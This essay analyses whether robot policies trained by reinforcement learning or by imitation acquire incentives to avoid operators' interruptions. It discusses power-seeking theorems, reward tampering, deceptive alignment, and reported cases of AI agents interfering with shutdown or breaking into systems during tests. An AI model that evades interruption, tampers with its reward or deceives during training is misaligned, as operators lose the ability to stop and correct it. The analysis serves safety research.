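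A training procedure isn't retargetable if it always produces the same behaviour or explores too little. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so rearranging the rewards can't train it to go to another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable and so to produce more power-seeking, though they present this as speculation about future systems.

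### How much the count can predict

Developers don't choose reward functions by rearranging rewards at random. Thorstad compares the theorem's reasoning to the case of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

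Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the designer draws the states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Replacing "off" in the robot's diagram with three connected charging docks would make five final places, and with random rewards a dock would be best 60% of the time. If a sophisticated agent would treat the docks as another way of being off, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If it would prefer the docks, developers could easily sideline it by providing them.

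This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad also argues that a tendency to preserve options falls far short of a tendency to disempower humanity, which the catastrophic version of the argument requires. But neither objection removes the incentive to avoid being switched off for a robot that earns reward for finished work. Being off earns nothing under that reward function, however many other reward functions would favour it.

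Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence that doesn't rely on reinforcement learning. He counts a situation as more powerful if it lets the agent choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get roughly the outcome its destruction would have produced, but it also has other options. He proves that when one set strictly contains another, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set.

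But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the ranking can depend on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this using two kinds of control, which are easiest to compare with three outcomes. With the first kind, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the others then happens half the time. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes prefers the first kind, which gives it a good result every time instead of 4/5 of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance of that outcome instead of 1/2.

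Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little about agents where power is hard to gain and widely shared. A robot arm on a factory bench is clearly in the second situation. Developers need to look at its actual reward and available actions to find out what incentives it has.

### Two routes past an operator

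*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for identifying such incentives. It uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram includes the agent's decision and its utility, which for a robot is the return. The agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

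Suppose a robot can carry a part to its slot by either of two routes. On route 1, an operator stops the robot 20% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds. Route 2 is out of the operator's reach and always succeeds, but the extra time costs 0.05 of reward. If a stop counts as failure, the diagram is:

```
   route --+--> operator's stop --> recorded success --+
           |                                           +--> return
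           +--> time taken ----------------------------+
```

The stop lies on a path from the route to the return. With a reward of 1 for success, route 1 is worth 0.80 and route 2 is worth 0.95, so a reward maximizer learns to go where the operator can't reach it. If the developers leave stopped attempts out of the training data, the preference reverses:

| Treatment of a stop | Value of route 1 | Value of route 2 |
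|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Left out | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The formal definition tests whether the stop itself matters or merely differs between the routes. The test keeps the robot on the optimal route but makes the stop occur as often as it would have on some other route. An incentive exists if this changes the expected return under every optimal policy. When a stop counts as failure, route 2 is optimal. Giving it route 1's stop rate lowers its value from 0.95 to 0.75, which still includes the deduction for the extra time, so the incentive is present.

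If route 2 were instead the faster one, a robot might take it even when stops had no effect on reward. It would then have no incentive to avoid the operator, but the operator still couldn't reach it. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition, so a robot without the incentive isn't necessarily one that people can stop. Their method also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, which in this example depends on the numbers. If the operator stops route 1 with probability p, the developers subtract a penalty k for each stop, and the detour costs c, route 2 is better whenever:

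> p · (1 + k) > c

With no extra penalty, stops on more than 5% of attempts are enough to make the detour worthwhile.

The strength of optimization also affects how often the robot takes route 2. Suppose demonstrators took route 2 in 1% of attempts, and developers use the earlier formula for keeping a policy close to its imitator. If the developers count stops as failures, route 2's share rises to only about 4% with β = 0.1, but the robot takes it almost every time with β = 0.01. If they leave out the stopped attempts, β = 0.01 nearly eliminates route 2.

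### Making a robot indifferent to interruption

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can produce different diagrams and therefore different incentives. The 2021 paper's solution for the recommender is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer raises the reward. The equivalent for the robot is to reward each attempt according to how it would have ended if nobody had stopped it.

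Leaving out stopped attempts achieves this only if the stops are unrelated to how well the attempt is going. Operators usually step in because something is going wrong. Suppose a careless motion would fail 30% of the time, and the operator stops two thirds of those attempts before they fail. Of every 100 attempts, 70 succeed, 10 fail and 20 are left out of the data. The measured success rate is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although the motion would succeed only 70% of the time without help. If the operator caught every failure, the measured rate would be 100%. The robot could then raise its measured return by getting itself stopped whenever an attempt was going badly.

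In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong want an agent to learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so the robot may learn to stay inside even on dry days. They model the interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's policy and ask whether the robot still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

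"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning can learn the best behaviour for a world without interruptions even while an operator interrupts it, under suitable conditions that include enough exploration. Q-learning updates an action's value using the next action it estimates to be best, even if the operator makes the robot do something else. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action the robot actually takes, so the operator's behaviour affects its estimates unless developers modify it.

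HIL-SERL's update also estimates future reward using the action the current policy would take next, not the one the operator took. An operator who takes over and lets the attempt continue therefore doesn't automatically lower the value of the robot's previous action. HIL-SERL only resembles the case Orseau and Armstrong analyzed, because their proof doesn't cover neural networks trained on a few hours of data. The protection disappears if the program records a stop as the end of the attempt with a reward of 0, because the update then has no next action to include.

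Some developers deliberately penalize the robot for interventions. Res-HIL subtracts a small penalty from the reward for the steps before an intervention, and *RLIF* uses the interventions themselves as the negative reward. RECAP doesn't penalize interventions directly, but it gives a negative reward for each step, so an interruption that prolongs the attempt lowers the return. An operator's decision to intervene is useful information, particularly when nobody can write down what went wrong.

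The penalty rewards whatever makes interventions rarer. This includes working better, as the developers intended, but also moving out of reach or hiding a mistake from the operator's view, if the robot can do so. Developers could check for this by stopping some attempts at random moments, regardless of how well they are going. Better work wouldn't reduce the number of random stops, so a fall in that number would suggest that the robot had become harder to stop.

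### Intervening in the reward itself

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that takes control of the process that delivers its reward. The agent has to learn its goal from ambiguous experience. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 each time it inserts a memory card. The reward could depend on the card being in the slot or on the number 1 arriving in the robot's computer. Ordinary successes fit both hypotheses, because the two events always happen together.

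An agent that plans ahead could test the hypotheses by making the number arrive without inserting the card. If the reward still came, the first hypothesis would be wrong. But no experiment could refute the second, because a reward always coincides with its own arrival. An agent that settled on the second hypothesis would have a reason to seize control of the signal and protect it from interference.

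The argument relies on strong assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does, and it must plan rationally, including about what is worth learning. It must not have a strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended. Testing the hypotheses must take few resources, and the agent needs a wide enough range of actions to take control of the reward and defeat people who try to stop it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. The possible remedies they discuss include imitation learning and quantilization, and they have concerns about both.

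No robot trained on a few hours of insertions comes close to meeting these assumptions. But a robot can interfere with its reward in a similar way by accidentally blocking the camera, as in the earlier example, without forming any hypothesis or plan.

In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when reinforcement learning gives an agent an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward process. A causal diagram of the memory-card robot shows why this incentive is hard to remove. The robot's action affects the card, the card affects the camera image, and the image determines the reward. The robot can also change the image more directly by blocking the camera. Developers can't remove the incentive to do this simply by cutting the image out of the diagram, because the robot would then have no reason to insert the card.

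### Training reward and deployed goals

These incentives describe what would raise a policy's return, but a trained network need not represent the return or choose its actions to raise it. Turner makes this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which Turner and Tadepalli summarize in their paper. Reward changes the network during training and so affects how it behaves in new situations, without guaranteeing that the network will pursue reward there.

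Training the two-route robot with stops counted as failures could produce a policy that takes route 2 out of habit, much as a cloned policy copies a demonstrator's detour. It could in principle also produce a policy that predicts where the operator can reach and avoids those places. The two policies would behave identically until the operator moved next to route 2. The first would still take route 2, where the operator could stop it, while the second would look for another way round.

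For current robot policies, the first description is usually more plausible. These policies turn camera images directly into short sequences of movements, and their training does little to make them represent operators' intentions. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable agents may eventually pursue goals represented inside the network, and that different rewards would produce different goals. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

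Most deployed robots also run with frozen weights, so nothing that happens to them changes the network. They usually receive no reward either. RECAP's value function, for example, isn't needed once training ends. Stopping such a robot takes no reward away from it and can't teach it new evasions, but it would keep any habit of taking route 2 that it learned in training.

Some robots compare expected returns while they run, for example when a Q-function scores the candidate actions in best-of-n selection. If the Q-function was trained on data in which stops counted as failures, it would give low scores to actions that tended to precede a stop. The robot would then select against interruption at every step, even with frozen weights, but only among the few candidates.

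### What a present robot can learn

A robot that tried both routes could learn the two-route lesson quickly. In 30 attempts by route 1, it would have about a 99% chance of being stopped at least twice, which would bring route 1's average below route 2's 0.95. The memory-card robot made at least 320 attempts in its 90-minute session. A lack of data therefore doesn't protect people from this kind of behaviour.

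Exploration is a bigger obstacle. Robots in these systems start from demonstrations and try variations close to them, often with commands that move the gripper only slightly. They could discover that a path a few centimetres further from the operator leads to fewer stops, but they are very unlikely to discover a long sequence of movements that disables a stop button, because the arm often can't reach the button and the sequence would earn no reward until all of it worked.

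Short horizons also limit what the robot can learn. With HIL-SERL's discount factor of 0.97 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away has about 5% of its full weight. A movement that prevents a stop ten seconds later therefore gets little credit. RECAP counts every step of attempts that last several minutes, so its training can connect an action with a much later interruption.

No one has reported a robot trained with HIL-SERL, Res-HIL or RECAP evading its operator, but the methods' developers didn't set out to look for this. At present, robots could plausibly learn small habits that make them harder to interrupt, and developers could easily mistake these for ordinary differences in style. Planned resistance to shutdown is far less plausible. Turner and Tadepalli made the same judgement about reinforcement learning agents in general in 2022, saying they weren't dangerous because they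 couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions. Software agents have since come closer to doing so. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly preoccupied with how their scorer worked.

A robot would have a stronger incentive to avoid being stopped if its return covered a longer period. Consider a robot that does 20 tasks an hour. If its return covers one task, avoiding a 20% chance of a stop is worth at most a fifth of a task, or 36 seconds of work. Now suppose its return covers an eight-hour shift, and a stop after the first hour would end the shift. The stop would prevent 140 tasks, so avoiding a 20% chance of it would be worth 28 tasks, or 84 minutes of work. Developers can avoid much of this increase by giving each task its own episode, even if the robot works all day.

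Open-ended tasks would give robots more ways to influence whether people stop them. A robot that tidies a whole house has to open and close doors, move objects and choose the order of its work, and some of those choices affect who can see or reach it. With a good world model, the robot could also predict which choices would lead people to stop it, without first being stopped.

A robot that kept learning while deployed would lose the protection of frozen weights. Each real interruption would become training data, and the robot would meet operators whose habits the developers had not anticipated. Periodic retraining on deployment records has the same effect more slowly. If those records mark every stopped attempt as a failure, developers could accidentally give the robot an incentive to avoid being stopped.

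## Whether an imitator avoids those incentives

Marking stopped attempts as failures can teach a reward-trained robot to avoid its operator. It has no effect in behaviour cloning, because the training program scores each predicted action before it has any physical effect.

### No path through the world

In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, an incentive to control something requires a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the score. The diagram for cloning is:

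```
   recorded observation --+--> predicted action -------+--> loss
                          |                            |
                          +--> recorded human action --+
```

During training, the predicted action directly affects only the loss. It can't affect the loss through the operator's stop, the camera or the battery, because the robot never carries out the prediction. The robot may even be switched off while the network trains in a data centre. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, likewise classify supervised learning on fixed data as having no incentive to change the data.

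In the earlier two-route example, an operator stops 20% of attempts by route 1 but can't stop any by route 2. If demonstrators took route 2 in 1% of attempts, an ideal clone also takes it in 1% of attempts, regardless of how the developers score a stop. Stops can still affect the clone through the choice of recordings. If developers discard every interrupted demonstration, route 2's share of the data rises from 1% to 1.25%, and the clone copies the new share. The effect is small, and further training on the same data doesn't increase it.

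### DAgger and the dropped part

In DAgger, the robot's own actions determine which situations it learns from. But each update only trains the robot to match the expert's labels, and never reinforces an action based on what followed it.

DAgger's stated objective creates more of an incentive to reach easy situations than its updates do. Ross and colleagues look for the policy that disagrees least with the expert in the situations the policy itself reaches, so a policy can score well by reaching situations where the expert is easy to match. Suppose an insertion takes 100 steps. One policy attempts it and disagrees with the expert on 5 of them. Another drops the part on the first step, where the expert's label was "hold on", and the part rolls off the bench. For the other 99 steps the expert can only answer "keep still", which the policy matches easily. The policy that drops the part has a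 disagreement rate of 1%, against 5% for the one that attempts the insertion.

DAgger's updates discourage the drop, because the label for that moment is to hold on. A reinforcement learning algorithm that gave the robot a reward of 1 each time its action matched the label would encourage the drop. DAgger's last step can encourage it too, because it returns whichever round's policy did best in validation. If an early round happened to produce the clumsy policy, this step would choose it. Ross and colleagues note that developers can skip the step, since running the policy from a randomly chosen round has the same guarantee.

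Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score. A present incentive is "revealed" to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "hidden" from one that would not. In the example, the incentive to drop the part is present, but it is hidden from the supervised updates and revealed only to the final selection.

In one of their experiments, adding a selection step could lead learners to influence the numbers they were predicting. A program repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess on any turn was zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable on the next turn, and so easier to guess. Programs trained with ordinary gradient training didn't use this trick. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically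 replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, the learners could come to use the trick heavily, even though their loss function hadn't changed. Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment prevented this here, but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

A company that trains many clones and keeps the ones operators interrupt least is selecting in a similar way. In the two-route example, the differences between clones would be small. A clone that took route 2 in 5% of attempts would be stopped in 19% of all its attempts, compared with 19.8% for a faithful copy. Telling those two apart reliably would take about 20,000 attempts with each. The selection would matter more if the clones differed more, or if the company repeated it many times.

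### Adversarial imitation brings the path back

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced GAIL, which avoids the compounding errors of cloning. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an observation-action pair came from the expert rather than the robot. The robot practises by reinforcement learning and earns reward for pairs that the discriminator gives a high D.

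An action can now earn reward because of where it leads, so the robot has an incentive to return to the demonstrated path after a mistake. Rewarding actions for their consequences can also create other incentives. Ho and Ermon prove that in an idealized version, the robot would reach each situation, and take each action there, exactly as often as the expert, so these other incentives would be harmless. If the situations included stops, the robot would be stopped as often as the expert.

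In practical versions, the incentives depend on the formula for the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines a common one, −log(1 − D), which is never negative. In its example, the expert takes two actions in order. For an insertion, these could be approaching the slot and pushing the part in. The reward is 0.69 for approaching, 1.10 for inserting and 0 for backing out, which the expert never does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot gets a return of 1.78 if it approaches and inserts directly, but 2.44 if it backs out once and approaches again before inserting.

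The formula can also affect how the robot responds to an operator, even if it imitates perfectly. When the discriminator can't tell the robot from the expert, D is 0.5 at every step. Suppose an operator stops an attempt 50 steps early and nothing after the stop earns reward. Without discounting, the effect on the return is:

| Reward formula | Reward per step at D = 0.5 | Effect of the stop on the return |
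|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.69 | Falls by 35 |
| log D | −0.69 | Rises by 35 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | None |

The first formula gives the robot an incentive to avoid the operator, and the second gives it an incentive to get itself stopped.

Published tests of these biases used grid worlds and simulated bodies, not operators. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) found that with log D, agents in the simplest grid worlds reached the goal even without demonstrations, because finishing ended the penalties. In worlds where touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the episode, the agents settled on worse policies. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, learning a separate reward for the state after the end, also did poorly in those worlds, apparently because it couldn't tell a good ending from a bad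 one. The third formula did better in the same tests, but Kostrikov and colleagues warn that its reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained robot, so the robot may learn to end attempts early.

A method can therefore count as imitation learning and still reinforce staying switched on.

Even for cloning, the causal argument rules out only evasion that training strengthens because it works. It does not establish how the trained network makes its predictions. A network could predict a chess player's moves by recognizing positions or by searching for good moves, and the loss would be the same if both methods predicted equally well. If the best way to predict people is to work out plans as they do, cloning could produce a network that plans, possibly towards goals nobody intended.

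### Cohen and Hutter's case

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a highly advanced supervised learner trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Because their argument is about supervised learning, it doesn't cover GAIL. The latest version of the paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, after a preprint.

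Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well. By contrast, developers train reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can safely treat the two differently.

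The historical half of the argument is much stronger than the psychological half. Nobody has ever had total control, so there is no data on what people would do with it. But an imitator that behaves like people in ordinary situations would be unlikely to gain total control.

The same reasoning applies to a robot arm on a smaller scale. If the demonstrators never dodged the operator, a clone that does is a bad copy, and its developers can reduce the error with better training. This is reassuring as long as the copy is good in the situations that matter. Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that it might not be, three of which are most relevant to robots.

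### Whether optimal planning is simpler than human planning

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible network trained to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the planning behind them, but shouldn't be expected to match it exactly. A person might plan over a limited time or want a limited amount of something, while the network might learn to plan without that limit. It could then have instrumental goals of its own.

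In Cohen and Hutter's version of the worry, a learner that prefers simple explanations may settle on "accomplish X optimally" because it is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a learner advanced enough to be dangerous could tell human plans from optimal ones, since even very careful human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success. They add that a network that imitated people in most contexts and planned optimally in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

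A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time and hesitates otherwise, and the network could learn either that description or one in which the demonstrator is 99% optimal. Suppose also that the 99% description is simpler, which favors it by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 before any data. If the steps were independent, about 480 of them would cancel that advantage on average, which is less than ten seconds of recording at 50 commands a second. Successive commands in real recordings resemble each other, so the evidence would build up more slowly, but developers have hours of recordings.

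However, the data can separate the two descriptions only where they predict different actions. In a 12-second demonstration at a bench where the operator can only insert a part, a planner that looks 12 seconds ahead would do much the same thing as one that looks a year ahead. The difference might appear only when the robot moved into a house. Cohen and Hutter's reply is convincing for an imitator trained on a broad record of human life, in which an unlimited planner would have had many chances to act differently, but it is weaker for one trained on a narrow task and then used elsewhere.

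Krueger was uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that mistakes in the copy might be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the network so that it can't plan. A small network that turns images into a second of motion is already restricted in nearly that way.

### Human reasoning inside the copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, raised a related objection in 2023. He argued that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must be able to reason that way itself. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, this reasoning would then lead to the conclusion that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends.

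They answer that predicting people requires only human reasoning, which is decent but a bit lazy and wouldn't use every available resource. They also distinguish computing a plan from carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. It might work out which emails would get some computers manufactured, but no computers will be made until something sends the emails.

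The second answer is less reassuring for a robot, because the robot carries out what its policy predicts. If a network predicts an operator's next movement by working out that the operator would use a stool to reach a high shelf, the robot moves towards the stool. Cohen and Hutter are right that this gives the subroutine no means of pursuing separate goals, but the robot still pursues the human's apparent goals, even in situations where the human would have noticed something wrong and stopped.

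### A hidden agent that imitates while it waits

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a more serious possibility called deceptive alignment. Applied to imitation, the idea is that the network comes to contain an agent with its own goals. The agent understands that training will alter it if it imitates badly, so it imitates well until developers deploy the network and then pursues its goals.

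Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, and give two reasons to doubt the imitation version. First, the agent would have to believe that the world continues after the next training update and that its choices can affect that world. Its task, helping the network predict the next human action, doesn't require this belief. Second, the agent would do nothing useful during training, because another part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the agent only approves the answer each time. Training should therefore tend to replace the agent with something simpler or more useful.

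They admit that this second reason depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. Training changes a parameter quickly only if the change affects the loss, so a useless part of the network could survive for some time. A large pretrained model might also contain knowledge of how training works, learned from text that describes it.

The story of an agent that waits for training to end seems least plausible for the motor policies in present robots. Such an agent has to know when training is over. In cloning, the next recorded observation depends on what the human did, regardless of what the network predicted, whereas on a running robot it depends on the network's own output. A policy with a long memory could in principle notice this difference, but one that receives only the current images and joint positions has no history to check.

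### People's means, copied along with their ends

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about catastrophe, and it is compatible with a great deal of ordinary instrumental behaviour. People recharge a robot before a long job, fetch a tool, clear a space to work in and keep fragile equipment away from the edge of the table. A clone trained on enough of this behaviour will do the same, including plugging itself in when its battery runs low, even though its training included no reward for having power.

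Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an imitator of this kind would acquire resources only in the ways its human does and wouldn't add its own instrumental goals. He expected such systems to be less prone to these goals than people are, provided they could remain uncertain about what the human wants and ask when unsure. He conceded that today's methods don't work like that. A present-day imitator might take a resource that was absent from its data, leave it alone or burn it.

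A copied habit can hinder supervision as much as a learned incentive to avoid it. If operators always shut the workshop door to keep visitors from walking into the arm, the cloned robot shuts the door too, and a supervisor may then be unable to see the robot. But further training on the same recordings won't make the robot better at avoiding supervision, whereas further training with such an incentive can.

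Developers can also demonstrate good behaviour around shutdown. For example, operators could record themselves moving the robot's arm to a safe position and holding it still whenever someone reaches for the off switch. Ordinary task recordings contain little of this because they usually end when someone stops the robot.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable training procedures can apply to cloning, because developers can retarget a clone by choosing different demonstrations. In the diagram with one "off" state and two benches, a clone goes wherever its demonstrators went. Developers can change any set of recordings that ends in "off" so that it ends at bench A or at bench B. At least twice as many possible sets of recordings therefore lead the clone to a bench as lead it to shutdown.

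But a machine that replays a recorded path meets the same condition, and nobody would say it wants power. For an imitator, the count describes the options of the people who choose the demonstrations. The robot will stay on if those people have reason to show it doing so.

### Situations outside the data

Two cloned policies can have the same loss and still behave quite differently in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations. What the robot does there depends on the network's design, its pretraining and chance.

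One response is to have the imitator ask for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that can then hand control back to its demonstrator, whereas in HG-DAgger the operator has to notice the problem. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control the whole time, its probability with the imitator running has an upper limit. The designers don't need to list the dangerous events in advance for this guarantee to hold, and the requests for help quickly become rare. The ideal version of this imitator needs too much computation to run, so a real robot would need an approximation, which the proof wouldn't automatically cover.

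Adding reward makes the gaps in the data more serious. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping an agent close to a predictive imitator doesn't reliably restrain it, even if the imitator is modelling a trustworthy person. The KL penalty described earlier illustrates part of the difficulty. In an unfamiliar situation, a well-calibrated predictor can't rule much out, so it might assign a probability of one in a thousand to a harmful action that the demonstrator may never have taken. A policy that always took that action there would diverge from the imitator by only 6.9 for that decision.

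### A reward-trained planner above a cloned policy

Many robots have more than one learned part. A language model may use the instruction and a view of the scene to choose a subtask such as "close the door", which a motor policy trained by imitation then carries out. π0.5 learned to choose subtasks by imitation, but developers can instead use a general-purpose language model as the planner, and companies commonly train those models partly with reinforcement learning.

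The incentives can then come from the planner that instructs the motor policy. A motor policy that follows instructions faithfully will close a door for any reason, including to keep an operator out, and nothing would make it refuse unless demonstrators showed refusals. With 20 skills to choose from, a planner can assemble 3.2 million sequences of five subtasks, and the demonstrators will have performed only a tiny fraction of them. The robot can therefore carry out a plan that no human showed it, even if each movement is a good copy of a human's.

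Such a planner can still use only the skills that the cloned motor policy has. To disable a stop button, for example, it would need a policy that can press or cover the button. This limit weakens as motor policies learn to follow a wider range of instructions. Researchers have staged small tests in which a language model directing a robot sometimes interfered with its own shutdown, though such behaviour reflects the planner more than the motor policy.

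A developer who wants the causal advantage of cloning therefore has to check how every part of the robot was trained, including parts bought from another company. Even if the arm's controller learned by imitation, the model that sends it commands may have been trained another way.

### Whether cloned policies plan

There is little direct evidence on whether cloned robot policies represent goals or plan towards them. Most published tests measure success rates, and a policy could succeed whether or not it does either.

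The limited evidence suggests fairly shallow processing in many cases. For example, Kajitsuka and colleagues' student policy succeeded much less often after they removed printed markers that were irrelevant to the task. LiberAI's model did far better at picking things up and putting them down than at its hardest tasks, some of which had many steps. We wouldn't expect either result from a system that reliably works backwards from a goal, although a poor planner could produce both.

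Some larger models do represent a goal in a limited, literal sense. For example, π0.5 generates a subtask in words before it generates a motion. But a subtask covers only the next few seconds, so it isn't evidence of a lasting aim that the robot would protect.

A better test would block the demonstrated route to the goal and open an undemonstrated one. In the two-route example, developers could block both routes and open a third. If a clone immediately took the third route in many such arrangements, that would be good evidence of planning. To test specifically for an incentive about stops, developers could train two clones on the same movements, one with recordings that show operators interrupting and one without, then compare how the clones behave near an operator.

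### Skill without a drive

An animal's hunger grows until it eats, so it keeps looking for food and tries other places if the usual one is empty. Eating reduces the hunger, and the animal learns from where it found the food. Its skill at foraging develops together with its drive to forage, so it is natural to assume that a competent robot must also want something.

A frozen cloned policy has no counterpart to most of these incentives. No drive has to build up in it while a shirt lies unfolded, and neither failure nor success changes it. The people who recorded the demonstrations were motivated to do the task, but the robot can use the resulting skill without that motivation.

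A policy trained by imitation can still look determined. If the demonstrations include second attempts, the robot tries again after a missed grasp, and it may keep trying as long as the camera shows a shirt on the table. A policy with memory could also copy the way people push harder after several failures. The robot could work through a shift, recharge itself and move obstacles aside only because operators did so in the demonstrations.

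An imitator's lack of a drive becomes apparent when its usual method stops working. An animal eventually leaves a feeding place that stays empty, but a robot trained to copy operators who always docked at the same charger may return there after the charger has been unplugged, and stay until its battery is flat.
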